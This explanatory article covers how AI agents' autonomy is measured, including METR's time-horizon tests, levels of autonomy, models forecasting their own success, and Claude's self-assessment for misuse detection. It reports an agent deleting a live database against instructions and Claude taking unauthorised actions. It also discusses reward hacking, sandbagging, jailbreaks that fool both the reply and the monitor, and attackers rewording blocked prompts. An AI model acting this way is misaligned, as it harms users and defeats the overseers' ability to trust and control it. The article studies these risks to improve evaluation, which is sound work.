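# Measuring the autonomy of AI systems: how far can they evaluate themselves?

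## What autonomy and self-evaluation mean

The autonomy of an AI system is the amount of work it can do, or is allowed to do, without help from a person. AI companies and outside testers try to measure it because a system that works alone is more useful, but its mistakes do more harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. An evaluation is an organised test of an AI system. In a self-evaluation, the system being tested, or a closely related one, does part of the evaluator's work. It is not yet known how much of that work an AI can take over before the results stop being useful.

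The question of how far AI systems can evaluate themselves arises from a shortage of skilled people. A common way to grade a task's difficulty is to pay skilled people to do it and time them, which gets expensive as tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, pays programmers at least $50 an hour. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee doubts that METR could find experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs.

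Models are becoming too capable for the existing tests to measure well. METR (2026) enlarged its main collection of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly saturated the larger collection, solving so many of the tasks that it could barely distinguish one strong model from another. In May, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which a model should succeed half the time. The next version, in November, added tasks far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues'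 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The same progress may also offer a solution, since models that have outgrown the tests can write code, read long logs and grade answers, which is much of what evaluators do. In March 2024 METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful work from start to finish without people, designed for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. The protocol called for a person to read the log of every attempt that scored below full marks and find out why, but METR already thought that a mature version might automate part of that checking.

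### Two meanings of autonomy

People use "autonomy" to mean two different things. One is a capability, the difficulty of the work a system can finish unaided, and METR's time horizon is a measure of it. The other is how much independence developers and users choose to give the system.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy should be treated as a design decision. They define an agent as software built around one or more AI models that can take actions, such as browsing the web or running code. They define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user, and illustrate all five with the same model, tools and user request for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

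| The user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises a report on demand, completes lines of code | Plans the work and drives it throughout |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises the reports | Edits the plan, keeps the data analysis, can take over the agent's share at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the project, and asks which literature to explore further | Comments and requests changes, but may have no means of taking over |
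| Approver | Picks sources, data and methods, and stops only for a password or a sign-off on the report's format | Answers when the agent is stuck or needs consent |
| Observer | Delivers a finished report with code and figures | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The model is equally capable in every row. A very capable agent has little autonomy in this sense if it has to ask before each step, while an agent with only a calculator has a lot if it does calculations in the background with nobody watching.

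In practice the two quantities can differ widely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares METR's estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.5, a 50% chance of success at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with usage records from Claude Code, its programming agent. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds before the agent stopped or a user stopped it, and only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable. The five hours are the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes are the time the agent ran. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a 42-minute turn may well include work that would take a person a few hours. Anthropic concludes that users grant models less latitude than the models could handle, which is plausible,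 but this comparison alone does not show how much less.

Confusing the two meanings can also distort judgements of risk. Some companies' safety frameworks set danger thresholds by whether a model can complete certain tasks on its own, such as earning money. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes two hypothetical agents taking such a test. One earns the money by itself and crosses the threshold, while the other stops to wait for approval, gets none, and fails. Outside the test, a willing user could give that approval with a single click, and the second agent could then earn the money too.

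Feng and colleagues therefore propose an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a standby user starts to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, then by giving feedback and direction, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. Classifying an agent that needs an operator takes five rounds, so testers may prefer to start from their best guess and work outwards. One may object that the help an agent needs depends partly on its capability, so the procedure separates autonomy from capability less cleanly than the definition implies. The standby user may also be another AI, in which case a measurement of how much human help an agent needs would involve no human.

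An agent's autonomy can also be assessed without running it, which avoids the expense and danger of live tests. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) does this by scoring the agent's scaffold, the code that gives a model tools and takes it through a job step by step. Feng and colleagues accept this as a preliminary check, but object that code does not capture how the user and agent interact once work begins.

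### Five jobs, and who does them

Evaluating autonomy involves five jobs. The first is designing the tasks, which means writing instructions, building the computer environment and deciding what counts as success. The second is running them, which includes connecting the model to a scaffold, choosing the settings, starting the attempts and restarting those that crash. The third is scoring the attempts. The fourth is checking for faults, such as a broken task, an ambiguous instruction, or a model that got its points by exploiting the scoring program (reward hacking). The fifth is interpreting what the scores imply about the model outside the test.

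A semi-autonomous evaluation gives some of these jobs to an AI and leaves the others to people. In METR's time-horizon tests, for example, people design the tasks, and software runs roughly 1,000 attempts and scores them. Language models and keyword searches then flag attempts that look like reward hacking, and staff look for more by hand. Several human reviewers check the flagged attempts and settle the scores. The attempts take about a day in theory, but METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to get to know the new model before the main run.

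Readers therefore learn very little from the statement that a model "evaluated itself" unless they know which job it did, because each job carries different risks. A badly designed task spoils one item, and anyone who reads the task can notice the problem. A lenient scorer shifts every result in the same direction, but the results still look orderly. When an AI misses faults, they stay hidden unless a person repeats the search.

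The five user roles also apply to evaluation, with the evaluator as the user. METR's reviewers decide what happens to each flagged attempt, so they are more than observers. If they only confirmed what the language model suggested, they would be approvers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that this role can become "meaningless rubber stamping" by people who have stopped paying attention, so an evaluation can have a person assigned to every stage and still run almost unsupervised.

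### Who counts as "self"

Self-evaluation also covers several degrees of kinship between the evaluator and the system under test.

The closest form of self-evaluation takes place in the same conversation, when someone asks a model how well it did on the work it just finished. The model has the full record of what it did, including every justification it wrote, and may keep justifying the work. In a fresh session, the same model has no record of the work beyond what the evaluator shows it. But its training is unchanged, so a misconception that caused errors in the work can also affect the grading.

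A model family is the set of models that a company releases under one name, such as Claude or GPT. Its members differ in size and release date but often share methods and data, and probably some blind spots. The loosest tie between an evaluating model and the model it tests is a shared developer. The two may belong to different families, but the company that chose the test, ran it and published the result also sells the tested model.

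Anthropic's study of agents in use is a self-evaluation in the two looser senses. Anthropic had Claude rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how independently Claude was acting in individual actions from customers' traffic. It used a model partly because of cost and partly because privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Without an AI's ratings there would have been none, and Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could.

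The more closely two models are related, the less their agreement shows, because they may share the same errors. If two strangers independently give a piece of work the same mark, their agreement is some evidence that the mark is right, but a model and its near-copy may agree only because both made the same mistake.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

A good measurement is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result, and valid, meaning that it captures what it is said to measure. Suppose a task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the scoring software tests the program on a single list. A model writes a program that ignores its input and prints the right answer for that list. The program gets full marks every time even though it cannot sort, so the measurement is reliable but not valid.

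ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The time it takes for the time horizon of new models to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported ten hours might really be a little over four, or 23.

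Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also question whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains. In their analysis, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. More attempts per model would make the estimates steadier but would not solve either validity problem.

The reliability of a measurement is easily confused with the reliability of an agent, which Rabanser and colleagues study and which includes whether the agent behaves the same way each time. For one of their twelve measures, they take an agent's success rate *p* on each task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small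 improvements in reliability of this kind. An erratic agent can still yield a reliable measurement if the testers run it often enough, just as a thousand coin tosses give nearly the same share of heads every time.

When an AI does the scoring, researchers usually check validity by comparing its scores with people's. Percentage agreement, the share of cases in which the two give the same verdict, is easy to understand but can overstate how well the AI judges. If 10 of 100 attempts at a hard task succeeded, a judge that calls every attempt a failure agrees with the correct verdicts 90% of the time without identifying any of the successes.

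Correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A judge that gives every essay exactly two points more than a human marker has a correlation of 1 with that marker but never gives the same mark. Its scores could be used to rank essays but not to decide which ones pass.

The false-pass rate is the share of failed attempts that a judge scores as successes. Suppose another judge recognises all 10 successes in the example above but also passes 9 of the 90 failures. Its false-pass rate is 10% and it is right about 91% of the attempts, but it reports 19 successes when there were only 10.

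In practice, such comparisons usually treat a human verdict as the truth, but people also disagree with each other, especially about work that has no single right answer. If an AI judge matches a human marker 80% of the time, that is poor when two human markers match 95% of the time, but about as good as can reasonably be expected when they match only 80% of the time themselves.

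## What models report about their own abilities and conversations

The cheapest way to have an AI evaluate itself is to ask it, which usually costs well under a dollar per answer. Before a task, someone can ask a model how likely it is to succeed, and afterwards whether the work is correct or whether the conversation was harmful. If the answers were accurate, evaluators could skip many of the long test runs that METR now needs, and users would know which jobs they could safely hand over. So far models have been poor at forecasting their own success at programming. Anthropic has had better results from asking its Claude models to report harmful conversations, although it checked those reports mainly against another AI.

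### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it completes about 70% of the tasks for which it forecasts a 70% chance of success. It discriminates well if it forecasts higher chances for the tasks it later completes than for those it later fails.

A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between the tasks it will complete and those it will fail, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model succeeds at 35 tasks out of 100. If it forecasts a 35% chance of success for every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which tasks to give it. If it forecasts 95% for each of the 35 successes and 90% for each of the 65 failures, it is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly. Anyone who knew this pattern could use a cutoff of 92% to tell which tasks it would complete.

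The simplest measure of calibration is overconfidence, the average forecast minus the success rate. For discrimination, researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen completed task a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Perfect discrimination scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

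### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning because a model that used it could solve a short task before giving its forecast, and would then be reporting on a finished solution.

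Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models overestimated less and distinguished the tasks better, but forecasts did not improve with general capability among the Llama and GPT models. Most Claude models were still worse at distinguishing the tasks than several models from other families.

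Barkan and colleagues then put the models in a simulated business to see whether they would learn from failure. Each model received nine job offers in a row. Each job was a single programming task that earned $1 if the model succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above 50%. A model that accepted every offer would break even on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would average 50 cents per offer. After each job the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could still see the whole record when later offers arrived.

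The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but they were poor because the forecasts were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be more selective. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half of the work, and its profits rose. It had not become better at telling good prospects from bad ones. It could already do this to some extent, but a model that accepts every job makes no use of that ability. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Even after repeated failures, every model still forecast success more than half the time.

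Barkan and colleagues found that a model's stated forecasts strongly predicted which offers it accepted. This suggests that the numbers a model types out reflect something that guides its actions.

Forecasts were worse on harder tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming jobs that require an average of 107 lines of changes across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model then forecast whether the attempt would succeed, working in a separate session with a different prompt and different information.

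Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts at several points. Before the attempt, the forecasting agent could read the task and search the existing code, but could not run or change anything. After the attempt, it saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and could explore the altered files. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a forecast. It could never see the results of the tests used to judge whether the patch worked.

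| Model | Actual success rate | Forecast before the attempt | Forecast after reading the patch | Forecast after hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (AUROC 0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Before attempting the tasks, Gemini forecast an average success rate four and a half times its actual one. A model that forecasts 99% on average has almost no room to rate some tasks as harder than others.

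On another measure, the Brier score, all nine sets of unadjusted forecasts in the table did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The score is the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, averaged over the tasks, so lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time would score exactly 0.25. The best score in the table was 0.26, for Claude after looking for bugs, and the worst was 0.77, for Gemini before the attempt.

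Before attempting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models came from three different companies, so judges can share an error even when evaluators avoid using models closely related to the one being tested.

### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected AI agents to predict their success better partway through a task than before starting it, as people usually do. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection of the same kind. Each model could use its tools up to 70 times per task and had to estimate its chance of success after every use.

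Most models did not get better at predicting their own success as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less so. Four of the ten models were significantly better after the work than at the first step at telling the tasks they would complete from the tasks they would fail. The Sonnet models got better at this for a while and then worse. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would complete, but it also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, until much of the gap had closed. Several of them improved again when asked to reflect on their submitted answers. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

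Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence move in the opposite direction. Their forecasting agent read the record of the attempt when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. For GPT and Claude, the drop did little to help distinguish successes from failures, because confidence fell about as fast on both. Only Gemini got better at telling them apart as the attempt progressed, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

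The two experiments used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. The forecaster's role may be part of the reason. Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had another agent watch for confusion and mistakes.

Claude's numbers also make it unclear what such forecasts measure. When the attempts were three quarters complete, the agent reading the record gave them an average 17% chance of success. After the same attempts were finished, an agent built on the same model read the patches and gave them 61%. The quality of the work cannot explain such a large increase. The stated confidence seems to depend heavily on what the evaluator shows the model and how they word the question.

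Seeing the finished work may even have made the forecasts worse. For all three models, AUROC was lower after reading the patch than before the attempt. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy-looking patch distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The agent that saw only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, because the solution needed an exact internal name that would be hard to find without outside documentation. The agent that saw the patch, which in fact failed, found the logic sound and gave it 82%.

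### Asking a better question

Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. One task required a library catalogue to return an additional identifier with its search results. An ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The agent told to look for bugs followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. The more thorough review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

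When most attempts fail, however, any change that lowers every forecast will improve calibration, even if the model gets no better at telling successful patches from failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the forecasts fell on each kind of patch. GPT's forecasts fell almost equally, by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the new instruction lowered them without improving the model's ability to tell the two apart. Claude's fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Both of these models seem to have improved at making the distinction, although with so few tasks this could still be chance.

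Evaluators can correct a model's overconfidence themselves by comparing its forecasts with its results on some tasks and fitting a formula that converts forecasts into expected success rates. With such a correction, GPT's average gap between forecast and success rate, measured within bands of similar forecasts, shrank from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction moves forecasts up or down without changing their order, so AUROC stays the same. Anyone who has the results of real test runs can therefore fix poor calibration easily, but fixing poor discrimination requires new information or a better judge.

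Relying on these forecasts can let broken patches into use. Kaddour and colleagues describe a natural arrangement in which patches with high forecasts go straight into use and a human reviews the rest. With a threshold of 70%, the false-pass rate under ordinary review was 72%, meaning that 72% of the failed patches had forecasts at or above the threshold. Hunting for bugs lowered the rate to 45%, so nearly half of the broken patches would still have gone into use without human review.

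The overconfidence does not seem to come from models favoring their own work. GPT gave higher forecasts to its own patches than to Gemini's, but so did Gemini, and both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Stronger models have since replaced all of those in the two studies. The newer models may forecast better, but greater capability alone did not reliably improve forecasts in the models that Barkan and colleagues compared. Neither study had people make the same forecasts, so it is unclear how the models compare with programmers, whose own estimates are often inaccurate. Barkan and colleagues point to earlier research with trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, in which models discriminated about as well as people or better.

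Models' poor knowledge of their own abilities has two advantages for safety. Some researchers worry that a model might deliberately score below its ability on a test, which they call sandbagging. To hit a chosen score, the model has to predict which questions it would otherwise get right. Suppose a model predicts that it can solve 90 tasks out of 100 and spoils half of its answers to score 45. If it can solve only 60, it will score about 30. Barkan and colleagues think that current models would miss their targets by enough for testers to notice. A model that can't predict which steps of an attack will fail is also less useful to a hacker, since a failed step can give the attacker away. Better forecasts would help evaluators but weaken both protections.

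### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Anthropic uses a model's reports about itself to find customers who misuse Claude. In late 2025, the company disclosed that suspected state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work on its own. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026 to look for such cases.

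After Claude replies to a user, Anthropic's software adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude answers with a compact assessment, which has five parts:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, such as one that may break Anthropic's usage policy
- what kind of harm it involves
- a score for how urgently a person should review it
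- whether Claude refused
- one sentence explaining what led to the assessment

The user sees none of this, and it does not become part of the conversation that Claude reads when the user writes again, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article about Anthropic's method on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

The assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token it computes intermediate results called keys and values, which the server stores in a "KV cache" for use in producing later tokens. When Claude finishes its reply, the cache covers the whole conversation, so only the added instruction and the few tokens of the assessment need new computation. A separate classifier, a model that sorts conversations into harmless and harmful ones,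 has no such cache, so it has to process the entire conversation from the beginning, along with its own detailed rules. 凤凰网 reports that some of these classifiers use nearly a quarter as much computing power as the system itself, while self-assessment adds less than 2%.

Anthropic also trained Claude for the job. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, studied the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. Training at this stage adjusted Claude based only on the text of the assessments, so that it would not also learn to imitate the harmful messages in the training examples. In a second stage, Claude practised on simulated conversations and earned points for meeting six criteria, including using the right format, identifying violations and their category, and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

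On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. This task has little in common with the programming forecasts, where the results looked far worse. The forecasting agents had to predict the results of tests they could not see, while a conversation usually contains the evidence that a request is harmful. Kaddour and colleagues also relied on prompts alone, and they suggest training models for the purpose as a next step.

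### What the 78% measures

Zhang and colleagues compared Claude's self-assessments with the verdicts of a stronger AI classifier, so the 78% measures agreement between two models. The share of all harmful conversations that Claude catches could be higher or lower. Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations and the classifier finds 80 of them. Claude would flag 78% of those 80, or about 62. It might also flag anywhere from none to all of the 20 that the classifier missed, so it would catch between 62 and 82 in total. Some of Claude's apparent misses may also be harmless conversations that the classifier flagged by mistake.

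Where the true figure lies depends on whether the two models have the same blind spots, which is likely because Claude learned what counts as harmful from a stronger Claude model. If the classifier it was compared against was that model or a close relative, the 78% partly measures how well Claude copied the stronger model. 凤凰网 names this as a weakness of the method, since Claude will probably miss whatever the stronger model does not understand.

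Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true ones, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose the classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would flag 780 of those, plus 1% of the remaining 999,000, which is 9,990. Only about one in fourteen of its flags would match the classifier's verdict. Some of the 9,990 could be real misuse that the classifier missed, but they would still count as false positives in this comparison.

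With so many flags, people can read only a small fraction of the conversations, so the priority score matters a great deal. The 94% for high-priority cases is therefore arguably more important than the 78%, although it is measured against the same standard.

Larger models did better at the task. 凤凰网 reports that when four sizes of model were compared at a false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest caught about 16% of the violations and the largest 96%. The 96% should not be compared with Fable 5's 78%, since the two figures probably come from different sets of conversations. Zhang and colleagues claim that the assessments will improve as the models do, because the same model holds the conversation and assesses it, and the trend across sizes supports this. The programming forecasts showed no such general trend.

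### Misleading the reply and the assessment together

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on a model that someone may just have deceived. Users can sometimes get around a model's safety training with a carefully written prompt, known as a jailbreak. Claude then assesses the conversation with the jailbreak still in its input, which O'Shei calls a "circular dependency". A small, separate moderation model may miss subtle misuse because it does not understand the context, but the jailbreak was not written for it and may well not affect it.

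The problem is more serious when the user has deceived Claude about the purpose of the request. Suppose a hacker claims to have a company's permission to test its defences. If Claude believes this, it will help and then report that the conversation was harmless, because both answers follow from the same false belief. A jailbreak can also work without this deception, for example by putting the request inside a role-play that makes it awkward to refuse. Claude may well answer correctly in that case, because the new instruction is to judge whether the conversation is safe, not to continue the role-play.

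A model can easily flag a conversation in which it refused a request, because refusing a question about a weapon, for example, already takes most of the same judgment. The assessment records whether Claude refused, so Anthropic can separate these conversations from the ones in which Claude complied. The catch rate for only the conversations in which Claude complied would be the best test of O'Shei's objection.

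The available evidence is mixed. In one experiment described by 凤凰网, researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data. Claude still caught such misuse almost as often as before, with rates of 80% to over 90% for fraud. It apparently relies on a general understanding of harm, so it may also catch new kinds of crime. But this result may not apply to users who deliberately try to fool the model.

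In an experiment with determined attackers, Anthropic used the assessments to block harmful conversations as they happened, but the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 explains that attackers can see which message triggered the block, so they can reword it and try again until one gets through.

### One layer among several

Anthropic responds by running the assessments in the background and relying on other defences as well. Users get no sign that Claude has flagged them, so they cannot use the flags to improve their prompts. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to the safety team. This should remove many false alarms, since an ordinary customer will rarely set off that many. It works less well for people whose honest work looks dangerous, such as security researchers. For them, an administrator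 can add a note to the instruction listing the permitted targets. Claude then does not flag work on those targets but still flags attacks on others.

Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer in a set of defences, and have also used it to improve their other classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company also has its models grade Claude's replies to test whether they keep to the usage policy, with human review as an additional check. Extra layers help to the extent that they fail on different conversations from the other layers. A classifier that never takes part in the conversation can catch a jailbreak that deceived Claude, but if it is also a Claude model, it will share some of Claude's blind spots.

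The best evidence for the method is that it found misuse Anthropic's other methods had missed, because this evidence does not depend on agreement with a classifier. 凤凰网 gives the example of one customer whose traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. In September the assessments also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance scams on a large scale. Such discoveries show that self-assessment adds something to the other layers, but not how much misuse gets past all of them.

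Claude has also reported in its assessments that, in some applications where it worked as an agent, it took actions the user had not authorised. This may be the most valuable use of the method for measuring autonomy, since a person would otherwise have to read long logs to find such actions. It is also where self-reports are most fragile. A model that oversteps by mistake has no reason to hide it, but 凤凰网 notes that a future model that had learned to deceive its users could lie in the assessment too. O'Shei recommends pairing self-checks with fixed limits on what the system can do, which "the model cannot talk itself out of".

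## METR's time-horizon tests and the human work in them

Because models forecast their own success poorly, evaluators still have to give them tasks and count how many they finish. METR's time-horizon test is the best-known measure of autonomy that works this way. It expresses the result as an amount of human working time, which people can understand without technical knowledge, and ErnestScribbler notes that people have called METR's chart of the results "the most important chart in the world". Software does most of the running and scoring, but people write the tasks, provide the times that define the scale, and settle the doubtful cases.

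### The steps and who does them

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The version in use for most of 2026 had 228 tasks from three collections: 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer ones from HCAST, and five AI research problems from RE-Bench. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result.

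| Step | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Write the tasks and the programs that score them | People |
| Find out how long each task takes a person | Paid contractors, or a researcher who estimates the time |
| Connect the new model and learn how it behaves | METR's staff |
| Choose a scaffold and fix avoidable failures on a small development set | METR's staff |
| Make six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all | Software, with staff restarting crashed attempts and repairing tasks |
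| Score the attempts | Software |
| Flag attempts that look like reward hacking | Language models, keyword searches and staff |
| Review the flagged attempts and correct their scores | Several people |
| Fit a curve to the results | Software, using a formula that people chose |

A language model does part of the evaluator's work in only one of these nine steps, and people check what it flags.

For an unreleased model, METR's staff set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. For a model with openly available weights, they have to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and stores none of the data, because most of the tasks are secret. Staff adjust the scaffold on a separate development set, because adjusting it on the main tasks would fit it to those tasks and might inflate the score.

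METR says it may skip some releases entirely because its capacity is limited. Its results page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

Running more attempts is easy to automate, but it adds less information than independent attempts would, because a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses METR's records of individual attempts, also lists correlated runs among five things that can bias estimates from repeated attempts. To learn much more about a model, METR needs more tasks, and each new task needs a human completion time.

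### From passes and failures to hours

METR counts each attempt as a pass or a failure and fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The formula is

P(success) = logistic(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. Because the logarithms have base 2, their difference is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When the task's length equals the horizon, the difference is zero and the formula gives 50%.

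Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.6. A 2-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so *x* is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the predicted success rate is about 77%. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer, so *x* is −1.2 and the rate is about 23%. For 80% success, *x* has to be about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below 8 hours, or about 1.6 hours. Someone who can accept one failure in five could therefore give this model tasks of up to about an hour and a half, rather than 8 hours.

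The software finds the *h* and β that make the model's actual results most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so 20 variants of one problem count about as much as four or five unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws random samples of the families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve to each one.

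A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed at some of them every time and fail at others every time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gives such a model the same kind of job every day may therefore find that it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

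A task's length also has to come from a single piece of work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier ones.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit a model's results on short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model does better on the tasks it usually fails. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

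Strictly better results can also lower a model's 50% horizon. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, so that it crossed 50% at a longer task length. This is a serious oddity in a measure of capability, although it matters less for comparing models that fail easy tasks equally often.

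### What the human times cost

The people METR hires to do the tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 5.

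Some tasks have no measured time because nobody attempted them or nobody who did succeeded. A researcher then estimates the length, sometimes after consulting an expert. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks have expert values.

Neither the measured times nor the estimates are precise. METR compared different people's times on the same tasks and found that about 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of the task's "true" length. For estimates, the factor is four. So a task that took one person 6 hours could typically take 2 hours or 18.

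Averaging over more people reduces the error, but halving it on a logarithmic scale takes four times as many successful attempts. The table gives rough estimates of what accuracy costs for a 40-hour task, based on METR's figures for the size of the error and a rate of $50 an hour, the lowest that Lee reported for METR's programmers.

| Source of the human time | Factor within which 80% of such figures fall | Pay for the attempts |
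|---|---|---|
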